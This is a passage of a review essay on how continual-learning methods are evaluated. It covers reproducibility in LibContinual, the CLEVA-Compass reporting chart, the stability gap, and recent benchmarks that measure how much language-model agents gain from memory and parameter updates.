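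The researchers first checked their code by running each method with the network, buffer and training settings from its original paper. Most scores came within 2 points of the published ones. The largest gap was for a replay method called ER-AML, which reached 18.1% instead of 24.3%. These results are encouraging for reproducibility, although a team that knows the published score can keep correcting its code until it matches. The results also suggest that differences in code explain less of the difficulty in comparing methods than supporters of shared software assume. Even accurate copies of the original experiments would not be comparable with one another, because their settings ranged from no stored images to 10,000, from two tasks to 50, and from small networks trained from scratch to large pretrained ones.

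Li and colleagues then questioned three assumptions they considered common in such experiments. The first is that a learner can go over each task's data many times, so they allowed only a single pass, in batches of ten images. Methods that train a network from scratch did very badly. On CIFAR-100, iCaRL's average incremental accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 63.7% with its original settings on ten tasks. RanPAC, a prototype method built on a pretrained network, reached a final accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 91.8%. These comparisons are rough because the single-pass results have no matching runs with several passes. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to networks having too little training to learn the classes in the first place, so forgetting is only part of the explanation.

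Rankings in the single-pass test also varied with the dataset. RanPAC beat MoE-Adapter4CL by 88.1% to 79.4% on CIFAR-100 but lost by 69.7% to 86.6% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. MoE-Adapter4CL adds small expert modules to a frozen network and learns how to divide the work among them. The two methods used different pretrained networks in the earlier check. If they also did so here, the reversal may be due to the networks and not the methods.

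The second assumption is that researchers can ignore differences in memory. One method stores photographs, another a copy of the old network, and a third a few prompts, but papers often compare only their accuracy. Li and colleagues measured everything a method stores beyond its backbone in megabytes. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91.4% with 100 MB, while WA, another replay method, reached only 82.3% with nearly 100 MB. Extra memory helped RanPAC much less. Its accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 88.3% with 16 MB to 89.6% with 439 MB.

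A common unit makes such trade-offs visible, but researchers still have to decide what to count. Leaving out the backbone favours methods that need a large one, such as RanPAC and the prompt methods, whose pretrained networks are far larger than the roughly 1.9 MB network that iCaRL trains. Li and colleagues do not always count memory consistently. They criticise L2P, an early prompt method, for using more than 440 MB, but their own worked example for it comes to about 0.49 MB, so their conclusion that L2P wastes memory is unreliable.

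The third assumption is that the classes within a task are similar. To test it, Li and colleagues combined five datasets of ten classes each, including handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing and photographs of animals and vehicles. In one version each dataset was a task. In the other they shuffled all the classes together before dividing them, so that a task might contain the digit 7, dogs and aeroplanes. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for five of the 20 methods they ran, with each method's rank among the 20:

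| Method | One dataset per task | Shuffled classes |
|---|---|---|
| RAPF | 87.9 (1st) | 80.4 (4th) |
| RanPAC | 87.1 (2nd) | 58.0 (11th) |
| ER-ACE | 85.9 (3rd) | 82.7 (1st) |
| iCaRL | 81.2 (8th) | 81.8 (2nd) |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.9 (17th) | 76.8 (6th) |

RanPAC led MoE-Adapter4CL by 34 points in the first version and trailed it by 19 in the second, a change far too large to be explained by variation between runs. Of the 190 pairs of methods, 50 changed order, though some of these were nearly tied. The effect of shuffling also depended on the metric. It lowered the final accuracy of the replay method OCM by 2.3 points but raised its average incremental accuracy by 9.3.

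Li and colleagues argue that RanPAC and the prompt methods rely on what the classes in a task have in common, and that MoE-Adapter4CL benefits from variety because it can assign different experts to different kinds of image. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not isolate them, because shuffling mixes the classes within each task and also spreads all five datasets across the stream. The learner therefore no longer moves abruptly from digits to clothing, which could explain why LwF, a distillation method, gained 15 points on a test the researchers intended to be harder.

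### Choosing the scenario

Researchers can use named scenarios and shared code to explain why results disagree, but they still have to decide which scenario to use. In LibContinual, a user can switch from several passes over the data to one, or from ordered classes to shuffled ones, by editing the configuration file, and this may change which method performs best.

Li and colleagues consider the shuffled version the more realistic test because new concepts often arrive in no particular order. One of their examples is a retailer whose shipment contains both smartphones and snacks. The shuffled version suits the shop camera if new products arrive in mixed deliveries. But a shop that opens a clothing department one month and a garden department the next is closer to the version with one dataset per task, so RanPAC's 87.1% is more relevant to that shop. For a similar reason, Farquhar and Gal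 declined to propose a single benchmark. Their examples included a hospital that cannot share patient records, a wind turbine that must adapt to the seasons, and a Mars rover that crosses new terrain and later returns to the old.

Researchers could instead test every method in every scenario. LibContinual offers two ways of delivering the data, supports two of the three scenarios of van de Ven and Tolias, and has three ways of composing tasks, for a total of 12 combinations. Running 20 methods five times in each combination would take 1,200 training runs for just one network and one memory budget.

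Supporters of standardisation can reply that a field needs to agree on only a few combinations, since ImageNet was also just one selection of images and classes, and its rankings held on new images. In LibContinual, however, about a quarter of the pairs of methods changed order when the same fifty classes arrived in a different arrangement. Researchers could still establish which method is best in an agreed scenario, but a shop whose products arrive differently would have to run its own comparison. Shared software would make that comparison much less work.

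## The case for disclosing set-ups instead of standardising them

If many teams have to run their own comparisons anyway, researchers could concentrate on describing the scenario they used instead of looking for one that suits everyone. Mundt and colleagues argue for this, calling the attempt to write one precise list of requirements for continual learning "ill-posed" because different applications may always need different scenarios. They propose the CLEVA-Compass (Continual Learning EValuation Assessment), a circular chart on which authors mark the choices they made.

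### Why one list of requirements is hard to write

Even the value of remembering old tasks depends on the application. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses three streams to examine joint training, in which a learner trains on its tasks together. Joint training gave a large and growing advantage on ten classes of images that changed gradually between 2004 and 2014. It did not help, and sometimes did harm, on a sequence of five unrelated classification datasets and on ten robot-manipulation tasks. A rule that every learner must retain as much as possible would suit the first stream but could penalise sensible behaviour on the other two.

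Mundt and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to older fields from which continual learning borrowed its experiments. Each field has its own assumptions:

- Transfer learning uses earlier tasks to do better on a new one, and it does not matter if the old abilities disappear.
- Online learning shows the learner each example only once.
- Active learning lets the learner choose which examples to learn from.
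- Open-world learning includes unfamiliar or corrupted inputs, which the learner has to recognise as such.
- Federated learning trains a model across many devices, where communication can take longer than computation.

They also list multi-task learning, few-shot learning (from very few examples), curriculum learning (from examples in a helpful order) and meta-learning (learning how to learn). A researcher who splits CIFAR-100 into tasks is running a transfer-learning experiment with an added test on the old classes. Allowing only one pass over the data makes it online learning as well, and adding photographs of unknown objects makes it open-world. Each version is a reasonable reading of "continual learning", but a method designed for one may do badly in another or be unable to run.

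The range of applications has widened since 2021, as researchers have begun to test agents built on language models. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists benchmarks in software engineering, epidemiological forecasting, strategic games and the prediction of world events from news. It adds one in which every task is a small machine-learning research project. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 sequences of assignments from 89 professional roles. It defines continual learning to include changes to an agent's stored state as well as to its parameters, so an agent that keeps better notes can count as a learner even if its parameters never change.

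Researchers have nevertheless kept writing lists of requirements. In *Benchmarking Continual Learning from Cognitive Perspectives*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derived theirs from human cognition and found that no method they tested met every item. If Mundt and colleagues are right, this is a weak criticism of the methods, since an application may need only some of the items. Lists can still be useful for describing benchmarks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* rates benchmarks against its list and notes that two of them, Continual World and COOM, give the learner the task boundaries. Farquhar and Gal, who listed five conditions, had already asked researchers to disclose which ones they had dropped.

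"Ill-posed" is therefore a fair description of a single list for all of continual learning, but not of a list for one application. For example, a chain of shops could state exactly what its cameras have to do.

### How to read the compass

The middle of the compass is a star plot with eleven axes, on which authors mark the kind of learning problem their method addresses. Four axes concern the data: whether the method picks its own examples, chooses the order of its tasks, handles several kinds of input (such as images and sound) and handles unfamiliar inputs. Three concern the conditions of learning: whether the learner can learn without being told the task, sees each example only once and trains across many devices. The other four concern the method's design: whether it uses several models, estimates its own uncertainty, models how the data are distributed and keeps old examples in a buffer.

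Each axis crosses two circles. A mark on the smaller circle means the method handles that aspect with supervision, such as labels, and a mark on the larger circle means it does so without. A method that stores the images closest to the average of each class needs class labels, so its mark for the buffer goes on the smaller circle, while a method that stores random images gets a mark on the larger one. Authors judge supervision separately for each axis, because a system that learns from unlabelled images may still need a label to choose which of its models to use.

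If an axis has no mark, the authors did not address that aspect. For task identity, this means the method needs the task label for each test image. Mundt and colleagues ask authors not to add marks for what a method might do in principle. They complain that surveys said some methods could work without task labels when nobody had shown it, and that later tests found some could not.

Lines join the marks into a closed shape because people compare such shapes quickly. A larger shape does not mean a better method. For example, a hospital that cannot keep patient records would see a buffer as a drawback, while a company with plenty of old data might see it as a strength.

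Around the star is a ring of fifteen measures, which authors mark if their paper reports them. Grouped by subject, they are:

| Subject | Measures |
|---|---|
| Data | Data per task, task order, stored data, generated data, openness |
| Resources | Optimisation steps, parameters, memory, computing time, multiply-accumulate operations, communication |
| Performance | Scores on each task, forgetting, forward transfer, backward transfer |

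Several of these measures are in the ring because forgetting is easy to prevent with enough resources. A learner can store nearly all the old data, or give each task its own network, which readers would notice from the number of parameters. Computation can be measured by counting multiply-accumulate operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. Unlike running time, this count does not depend on the hardware.

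Openness describes how much of what the learner encounters is unknown to it. For classification, Mundt and colleagues quote this formula:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the learner has to identify. Suppose the shop camera is trained on 32 products, has to identify those 32, and encounters 68 products in testing. Its openness is 1 − √(64/100), or 0.2. If it encountered only the 32 products it knew, its openness would be 0.

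Authors may instead report the probability that an input is unknown, which depends on how often customers show the camera the other 36 products. Two papers can therefore both mark openness but report quantities that are not comparable. The marks also leave out the values. A mark for stored data shows that the paper gives the buffer size, but readers still have to look up whether the buffer held 200 images or 5,000.

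### Five methods tested on similar images

Mundt and colleagues demonstrate the compass on five methods, all of which researchers first tested on the same kind of image data, such as MNIST or CIFAR with new classes arriving over time. These are some of the choices that set them apart:

| Method | Distinctive choices |
|---|---|
| OSAKA | Learns online after pretraining; unknown classes can appear during the test; infers the current context |
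| FedWeIT | Many devices learn together; the design aims to save communication, parameters and memory |
| A-GEM | Stores randomly chosen examples; trains with a description of each task |
| VCL (variational continual learning) | Estimates uncertainty; has to be told the task at test time |
| OCDVAE | Recognises unfamiliar inputs; handles images and sound; can choose its next task and examples |

A table of forgetting scores would hide most of this. Suppose, with invented figures, that VCL forgets 5 points and OSAKA forgets 12. VCL's algorithm might be better, but the 7-point gap could easily come from the set-up. VCL is given the task each test image belongs to and can go over each task's data several times, while OSAKA has neither advantage. Whether the task was given changed the accuracy of elastic weight consolidation on split MNIST by far more than 7 points.

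The table would also leave out how much communication FedWeIT saves. A company with cameras in a thousand shops might accept more forgetting in return for sending less data between them. Similarly, OCDVAE's ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs adds nothing to its score if the test contains only classes it has already seen.

Filling in the compass takes judgement, and even the choices of its designers, Mundt and colleagues, are open to dispute. They write that four of the five methods train on each task's data several times, and name OSAKA as the example of online learning. But the researchers who introduced A-GEM also let the learner see each new example only once, apart from those it kept in its buffer. A reader who relied on Mundt and colleagues' description would miss this similarity between A-GEM and OSAKA.

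### When the problem is not classification

All five methods, like most others in the field, were first applied to image classification. Mitchell and colleagues, including Mundt and Kristian Kersting from the compass team, argue in their 2025 position paper that methods designed for classification may fail on other problems.

One of their examples applies iCaRL to facial expressions. iCaRL fills its buffer with images whose average, in the network's internal representation, is close to the average of their class, so each image must belong to a single class. But a common way to describe expressions uses 12 "action units", groups of facial muscles that can each be active or inactive, which gives every image 12 labels. Treating each combination as a class would give 2^12, or 4,096, classes, and the 2,000-image buffer from iCaRL's original experiments could not hold even one image of each. With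 32 action units there would be about 4.3 billion combinations. Treating all expressions as a single class does not work either, because an average of smiles, frowns and other expressions represents none of them well.

Mitchell and colleagues argue this from analysis, without an experiment. In practice, many muscle combinations may be rare, which would reduce the number of classes. A method that stores random examples, such as A-GEM, also avoids the problem. The compass helps here because it marks the two ways of filling a buffer differently, so someone with facial data could see which methods depend on class labels.

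Mitchell and colleagues describe three challenges for methods that have to work beyond classification. One is that tasks can change continuously. For example, a robot that pushes closed boxes has to adjust to the weight inside each one. The centre of mass can vary smoothly from box to box, so there is no natural point at which one task ends and another begins. Some forgetting may even be desirable, because some of the robot's old behaviour will have been mistaken.

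Choosing how to measure similarity is another challenge. Suppose a robot arm must keep its hand on the surface of an imaginary sphere to avoid collisions. Elastic weight consolidation keeps important parameters close to their old values, but this does not guarantee safety, because even a small change in the parameters might move the hand off the surface. Similarity can also depend on the direction of the comparison. If the buffer contains examples of tasks A and B and the new data come only from B, there is no new task, but if the buffer contains only B and the new data come from both, A is new.

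The remaining challenge is that a classifier is trained to pick which of its known classes best fits an image, but not to estimate how likely such an image was. Mitchell and colleagues suggest training models to estimate this likelihood or to generate examples. Such models could detect new tasks more easily and rehearse old ones on generated data.

The problem of continuity also affects the compass, because six of its fifteen measures assume that someone has cut the stream into tasks: data per task, task order, scores on each task, forgetting, forward transfer and backward transfer. Mundt and colleagues say that authors can relax these boundaries, but where the cuts fall still affects the measurements.

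Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*. They trained a small student network to copy the outputs of a small teacher network while gradually moving the teacher's parameters along a fixed path. They then divided the same path into more or fewer tasks without changing the total amount of training. With more tasks, the student ended up worse on the parts of the path that differed most from the final task. It did better on parts that resembled the final task, even when these came much earlier. The developers of the box-pushing robot could therefore mislead readers with an accurate forgetting score unless they also reported where each task began and ended.

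### What the marks leave out

If two papers have different compasses, readers know that the scores may not be comparable, but not whether the difference in set-up changes the scores by half a point or by fifty. Even if the simple additive model described earlier were true, readers could not subtract the set-up's effect without knowing its size. Researchers would have to measure it by changing one choice at a time, which is easier with shared software.

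Exact matches between compasses will probably be rare. Each of the eleven axes can have no mark, a mark on the smaller circle or a mark on the larger one, so there are 3^11 (177,147) possible star plots. A warning that two set-ups differ gives little help in choosing a method if it applies to almost every pair of papers. Mundt and colleagues do not offer the compass as a way to rank methods. They advise great caution in comparing their five examples and say that aligning the set-ups would take a lot of work.

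Two papers can also have identical compasses and still differ in something important. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) found in *Same Methods, Different Rankings* that conclusions about methods can depend strongly on which of a network's parameters researchers train. The compass does not show this, or whether the network was already trained on other data. Mundt and colleagues deliberately left out error bars and the tuning of settings, which a general reproducibility checklist for machine learning already covered. They also left ethical questions and intended uses to separate documents about models and datasets, and recommend publishing those documents alongside the compass.

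They also acknowledge that the compass reflects a statistical view of learning and does not capture causality well. In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) illustrate why this matters with three tasks in which a network had to decide whether an image contained both a sphere and a small cube. In the first task, a blue object appeared in every image that contained both, and in no others. In the second task the misleading clue was a metal object, and in the third it was a large one.

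A network can get every answer right in the first task by looking for blue and ignoring the shapes. In one version of the dataset, a network trained on all three tasks together could learn the true rule, while one trained on them in sequence could fail to, even if it kept every earlier image. A paper using this dataset could have the same compass as a paper whose images had no misleading clues.

Researchers sometimes cannot disclose what readers need to know. Korte and colleagues point out that some large pretrained models were trained on undisclosed data. Researchers who start from such a model can describe the training they added, but they may not know whether the model's original training data included examples from the "new" tasks.

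### How far the compass has spread

There is little evidence that other researchers have adopted the compass. Mundt and colleagues provided a graphical program, a Python script and a template for papers to make it easy to fill in. They hoped that authors would add their charts to a public repository, which would grow into an overview of the field. When they published the paper, the repository contained only their own five examples.

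Completed compass charts are hard to find in later papers. Busch, Mundt, Kersting and colleagues cite the compass only in passing, and Mitchell and colleagues do not include filling one in among their nine recommendations for the field. Other researchers may have used it in appendices or to plan their experiments, so this evidence at most suggests that few have adopted it.

Better reporting does not seem to have become routine by other means either. *Online Continual Learning* (2025), a review of research on learning from data seen only once, dropped a planned table of the reasons for each component in the methods it covered because too many papers did not explain their choices. The review also found papers that used different names for functionally identical metrics, and it asked authors to define their metrics mathematically. In 2025, Li and colleagues still found inconsistent data processing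 and memory accounting. In October 2026, Korte and colleagues reviewed what benchmarks specify and found omissions that left some reported comparisons unsupported.

One likely reason is that authors do the work of disclosure while others get most of the benefit. A completed compass also draws attention to what the authors did not test, which may discourage them from publishing it. Conferences could require a compass with every submission, much as they have introduced reproducibility checklists, but reviewers would then have to check that the marks were accurate.

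## The case for testing the whole learner while it runs

Reviewers would have much less to check if researchers scored the whole system while it runs. A shop that buys a camera system gets its network, buffer, labelling rule and update schedule together. If these parts depend on one another, as Mundt and colleagues argue, a score for one part alone describes something no shop will use. Researchers can instead keep the parts together, give the learner a stream of data and measure how well it performs as it runs.

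Researchers can test the whole learner while it runs, whatever mechanism it uses. But they have to measure often enough to catch its failures and separate what it could already do from what it learned from the stream.

### What scores at task boundaries miss

The accuracy matrix gets a new row only when the learner finishes a task. *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) tested networks after every training step. In one experiment, a network with a replay buffer learned the 100 classes of MiniImagenet, a subset of ImageNet, in 20 tasks. When a new task began, accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply and then partly recovered. The paper calls this temporary loss the stability gap.

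Suppose the shop camera recognises 80% of February's products when training on March's products begins, and that tests during March give 80, 45, 30, 52, 66 and 74. The accuracy matrix records only the 80 and the 74. De Lange and colleagues defined metrics that also capture the dip:

- Average minimum accuracy, or min-ACC, takes the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the learner finished training on it, and averages these minimums. The minimum for February's products is 30. If January's products fell as low as 40, min-ACC would be 35.
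- Windowed forgetting takes the largest fall within any run of w consecutive tests, and averages it over the tasks. If w is 3, the largest fall for February's products is 50 points, from 80 to 30.

The minimum accuracies that min-ACC averages can occur at different times, so min-ACC may be lower than the average accuracy at any single moment. Windowed forgetting needs no boundaries between training tasks, so it suits streams that change gradually. But its window is a fixed number of tests, so a window of ten tests covers ten training steps if researchers test at every step and about 10,000 if they test at every thousandth step.

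On MiniImagenet, the network's final average accuracy was 32.9%, but its min-ACC was 0.5%, which means that at some point after learning each earlier task, it had lost almost all ability to recognise that task's classes. The largest fall in accuracy within ten steps averaged 56.6 percentage points. When the network was tested only at every thousandth step, min-ACC was 3.6%, because the sparser tests missed the lowest accuracies.

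De Lange and colleagues explain the gap using the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change at each training step. When a new task begins, the network already fits the stored examples, so their gradient is close to zero and the new images determine nearly the whole change. The first few steps therefore make the network worse at earlier tasks. As the error on the stored examples rises, their gradient grows, and the network relearns what it lost.

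Elastic weight consolidation and distillation have a similar weakness, because their penalties are zero at the first step of a new task, when the network hasn't yet moved away from its old parameters or outputs. Both showed the gap, even in the task-incremental scenario. Gradient Episodic Memory, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced along with the accuracy matrix, had a larger gap than ordinary replay on split MNIST, even though it restricts any step that would increase the error on stored examples. The explanation does not fully account for this result.

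The gap also widens as tasks differ more, and the usual metrics understate how much. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on three versions of MNIST, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation between versions from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while min-ACC fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. They had tuned the networks for the highest average accuracy. Tuning for min-ACC might have made the dips shallower, but perhaps with lower final accuracy.

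### Frozen and continuing deployment

These dips harm users only if they rely on the network while it is training. *Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2020) distinguishes "static deployment", in which developers freeze a model before use and may resume training later, from "never ending learning", in which the model keeps training in use. A related distinction is between a model that must be ready by some milestone and one that must be ready at any time.

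The stability gap doesn't affect a shop that installs a finished version at the end of each month, but a camera that trains during opening hours could misread most of February's products for part of a morning. The company could avoid this by letting the old version serve customers while a copy trains, though it would then need a second copy and the camera would learn new products later. Final average accuracy is therefore a poor measure for a camera that learns in use, though it is reasonable for a shop that installs finished versions.

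Lesort chose to work on frozen models because developers can assess them before release and know they will not change afterwards. A model that keeps learning is harder to assess, and in 2020 Lesort considered the learning process too unstable to continue after release. De Lange and colleagues add a security concern, which is that someone who controls part of the stream could change it abruptly to cause a temporary drop in accuracy.

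Agents built on language models blur the distinction, because they can learn while their parameters stay frozen. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents repeated attempts at 97 tasks. On the first attempt, agents using Mistral Large solved between 5 and 9 tasks, with no significant difference between those with a memory and those without. Over later attempts, the agents with a memory improved, while the agent without one stayed at about the same level. A developer who assessed only the frozen model would miss this improvement, as well as any mistakes that such an agent writes into its memory.

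### Measuring learning as a gain

An agent can do well on a stream of problems because it learned from earlier ones or because its underlying model was already good. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) is designed to separate the two by running each system twice. The stateful run keeps what the system has accumulated from earlier problems, and the stateless run resets the system before each problem. The gain is the difference between the two scores.

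The benchmark has six tasks, each a sequence of 12 to 120 problems. The tasks cover software engineering, radio spectrum monitoring, the study of disease, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored in tables and columns with obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

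Every task has to meet three criteria:

- Systems start well below the maximum score, and cannot know the relevant facts from their earlier training.
- The problems share a hidden structure that a system can discover, such as the way the database stores prices.
- Earlier problems give feedback that helps with later ones.

Two of the researchers checked each task, and two or three specialists in its field then judged whether it was realistic and whether experience should help. Asawa and colleagues argue that the criteria rule out chaining problems from existing benchmarks. Those problems are meant to be varied and independent, so a strong model could solve a chain of them without learning from the sequence. Splitting CIFAR-100 into tasks avoids this difficulty if the network starts untrained, but a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge.

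To average over tasks with different scales, the benchmark divides the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful score − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

Suppose the maximum score is 1. A system that rises from 0.40 to 0.55 has a normalised gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 0.25. One that rises from 0.70 to 0.76 has a normalised gain of 0.06 / 0.30, or 0.20. The second system is much better at the task but has the lower gain, so a buyer who looked only at the gain would choose the worse product. Dividing by the gap between the starting score and the maximum can also make tiny improvements look large. A system that rises from 0.95 to 0.97 has a normalised gain of 0.40, and a little random variation could produce or remove it.

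The benchmark therefore also reports a normalised reward, which uses the same formula but puts one fixed score in place of each system's own stateless score. The fixed score is that of GPT-5.4 without any memory of earlier problems. These were some of the results in June 2026, in per cent:

| Model | Way of keeping experience | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain in-context learning | 22.3 | 25.4 |
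| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code (a coding agent) | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain in-context learning | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain in-context learning | −5.6 | 6.2 |

Plain in-context learning keeps the whole history in the model's context. With the notepad, the model keeps notes and rewrites them as it works. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons.

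The best system achieved about a quarter of its possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms systems built to manage memory. The highest scores in the table support this, but not every comparison does. On GPT-5.4, Mem0 and plain in-context learning had nearly the same gain. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better than plain in-context learning on both measures, though the margins of error overlapped. Mem0 and ACE ran only on GPT-5.4, so their results with other models are unknown.

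The comparison with Mem0 also depends on the baseline. Each system's gain is relative to its own stateless run, and Mem0 had more to gain because its stateless run was weaker than that of plain GPT-5.4. The reward column measures gains against the same stateless GPT-5.4, and there Mem0 trails by 15.1 to 20.1. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) also uses a shared baseline for all methods with the same model and stream. The order of the gains then matches the order of the scores, and a method cannot look better by doing badly without its memory.

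Averages over the six tasks also hide where the gains came from. The leading system clearly learned in sales forecasting and spectrum monitoring, but hardly at all in poker, software engineering or the medical studies. In the database task, much of its gain over the stateless runs arose because those runs often scored zero.

Asawa and colleagues also divided each gain into two parts. One is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when a system can rely only on older experience. The other is the gain on the problems that follow, when it can also use recent feedback. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the most stable learning, while plain in-context learning and Claude Code adapted better to new conditions. ACE, and plain in-context learning with GPT-5.4, kept almost nothing useful across a change. Dividing the gain this way is more informative than reporting a single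 gain, and it requires no access to the system's internals.

### Newer models and longer runs

Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed 12 systems on 25 November 2026, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, from April. Some of its figures differ from those in the June paper. Plain in-context learning and Claude Code, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, shared the highest gain, 24.1%. On GPT-5.4, Mem0 now had a higher gain than plain in-context learning (22.4% against 18.9%), though still a lower reward. The notepad's gain on the same model had doubled from 7.8% to 15.6%. The June ranking is therefore not settled even for the systems it covers, and it does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

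*Routed Continual Learning* (October 2026) reports gains over a stateless baseline for four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In-context learning without routing gained almost nothing, from −0.029 to 0.043 depending on the model. With routing, in-context learning gained 0.159 to 0.307, and the full method gained 0.207 to 0.381. These numbers may come from a different stream, so they should not be ranked against the 25.4%. Still, they show that keeping all experience together can be nearly useless in one test and the leading approach in another.

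Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests learning with an obscure board game in which a player can complete up to 21 objectives. An agent plays ten games, taking notes, and its score is the better of its last two. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts the score of an agent that gets only two games. In July 2026 the differences were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting completed 5 more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. Newer models are learning more from practice, at least in this game.

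Researchers who test a whole system must still choose its settings. When a game's record becomes too long, the agent summarises it, and in August 2026 Epoch AI compared two thresholds for doing this. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower threshold, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Using one threshold for both models would have favoured one of them by accident. Epoch AI responded by reporting each model's better result, but later stopped doing this for most models because of the cost.

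The length of the stream matters too. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are shorter than many real deployments. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) objects to averaging over such short runs and proposes measuring performance late in a long one. A system that spends its first twenty problems exploring might have a poor average but perform excellently from then on. A short test can also overrate a system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly condensed an agent's written memory. The memory helped at first, but as the rewriting continued, the agent did worse than one with no memory.

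Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page describes another benchmark with almost the same name. That benchmark tests whether a model can learn from material supplied with a question, but does not follow the model through a stream.

### Eight methods under one protocol

Continual Learning Bench has so far compared ways of managing text, but not methods that change a model's parameters. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tests both kinds under one protocol. A learner goes through the stages of a stream in a fixed order and may update itself between stages by any method, within a compute budget. The researchers then test it on every stage and record the results in an accuracy matrix, which has an extra row for the original model. They compute backward and forward transfer from this matrix.

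All eight methods started from the same language model, Qwen3-8B:

- GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE adds to a playbook.
- SFT trains the parameters on correct answers, and SDFT also pulls the model towards its previous version.
- GRPO and SDPO train the parameters on the model's own attempts, using rewards or preferences.
- Cartridges trains a small add-on for each stage, and In-place TTT adjusts some parameters for each input and then resets them.

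The results differed greatly with the kind of change:

| Change in the stream | A good result | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks in turn | SDFT finished at or above the original model on all three | GEPA lost nearly all its improvement on financial questions after training on biology |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia | GRPO learned some new facts without losing unchanged ones | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
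| Company reports from successive years | SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on later years | GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse on later years |

SDFT is the best method in the first row and among the worst in the second. The pull towards its previous version helped it accumulate skills, but not replace one fact while leaving others alone. GEPA, by contrast, learned the most new facts on Wikipedia, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO did well on Wikipedia because the answers gave it a clear reward. In the company reports, where the task was to predict whether a share price would rise in the next 30 days, the reward was mostly noise.

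The third row is the weakest evidence. Guessing would score about 50%, and fewer later years remain to test on as training moves forward, so SDFT's rise to 62% could partly reflect which years were left.

In a fourth experiment, agents carried out chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on what the agent had done before. Unlike a recorded stream, this setup includes changes the agent caused. ACE raised the success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and SFT raised it from zero to 40.0%. These results do not show which method is better, because ACE ran on a 32-billion-parameter model and SFT on an 8-billion-parameter one that learned from a stronger model's successful attempts.

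The researchers say that their results are not a definitive ranking of methods. The protocol does show that the same test can evaluate methods as different as rewriting instructions and retraining a network. As with scenarios, users still have to pick the test that matches their own stream.

Running a learner through more than one round of updates can also change how well it appears to work. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used GEPA and two other methods to improve an agent on one set of programming tasks, and then added new tasks. GEPA raised the success rate on the first set from 62.5% to 70.8%. On the expanded set, the same agent scored 54.5%, below the unoptimised agent's 56.8%. Its instructions had grown from 5 lines to 103, many of them lessons about particular tasks.

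This looks like overfitting, but the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 22 tasks attempted twice each, which would make GEPA's shortfall on the expanded set a single attempt out of 44. The three researchers also work for RELAI.ai, whose method came first at every stage. The experiment gives good reason to test in rounds, but much weaker reason to trust its ranking of the methods.

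### What persistence changes

Even a clear gain may have a less interesting cause than it seems to. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) compares agents that keep their session and files from one small machine-learning project to the next with agents that start afresh each time. Each project usually lasts 30 minutes. The main measure is the average quality of the best solution so far over the whole period, with quality counted as zero until the agent produces a valid solution.

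All five agents did better on this measure when they kept their state, but their final solutions hardly improved. The gains are in points on a 100-point scale:

| Agent's model | Gain over the whole period | Gain in the final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

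Much of the gain in the first column comes from reaching a valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 reached its first one 9.2 minutes earlier when it kept its state. If that solution scored 70 points, the earlier arrival alone would add 9.2 / 30 × 70, or about 21 points, in a 30-minute project, enough to account for its entire gain.

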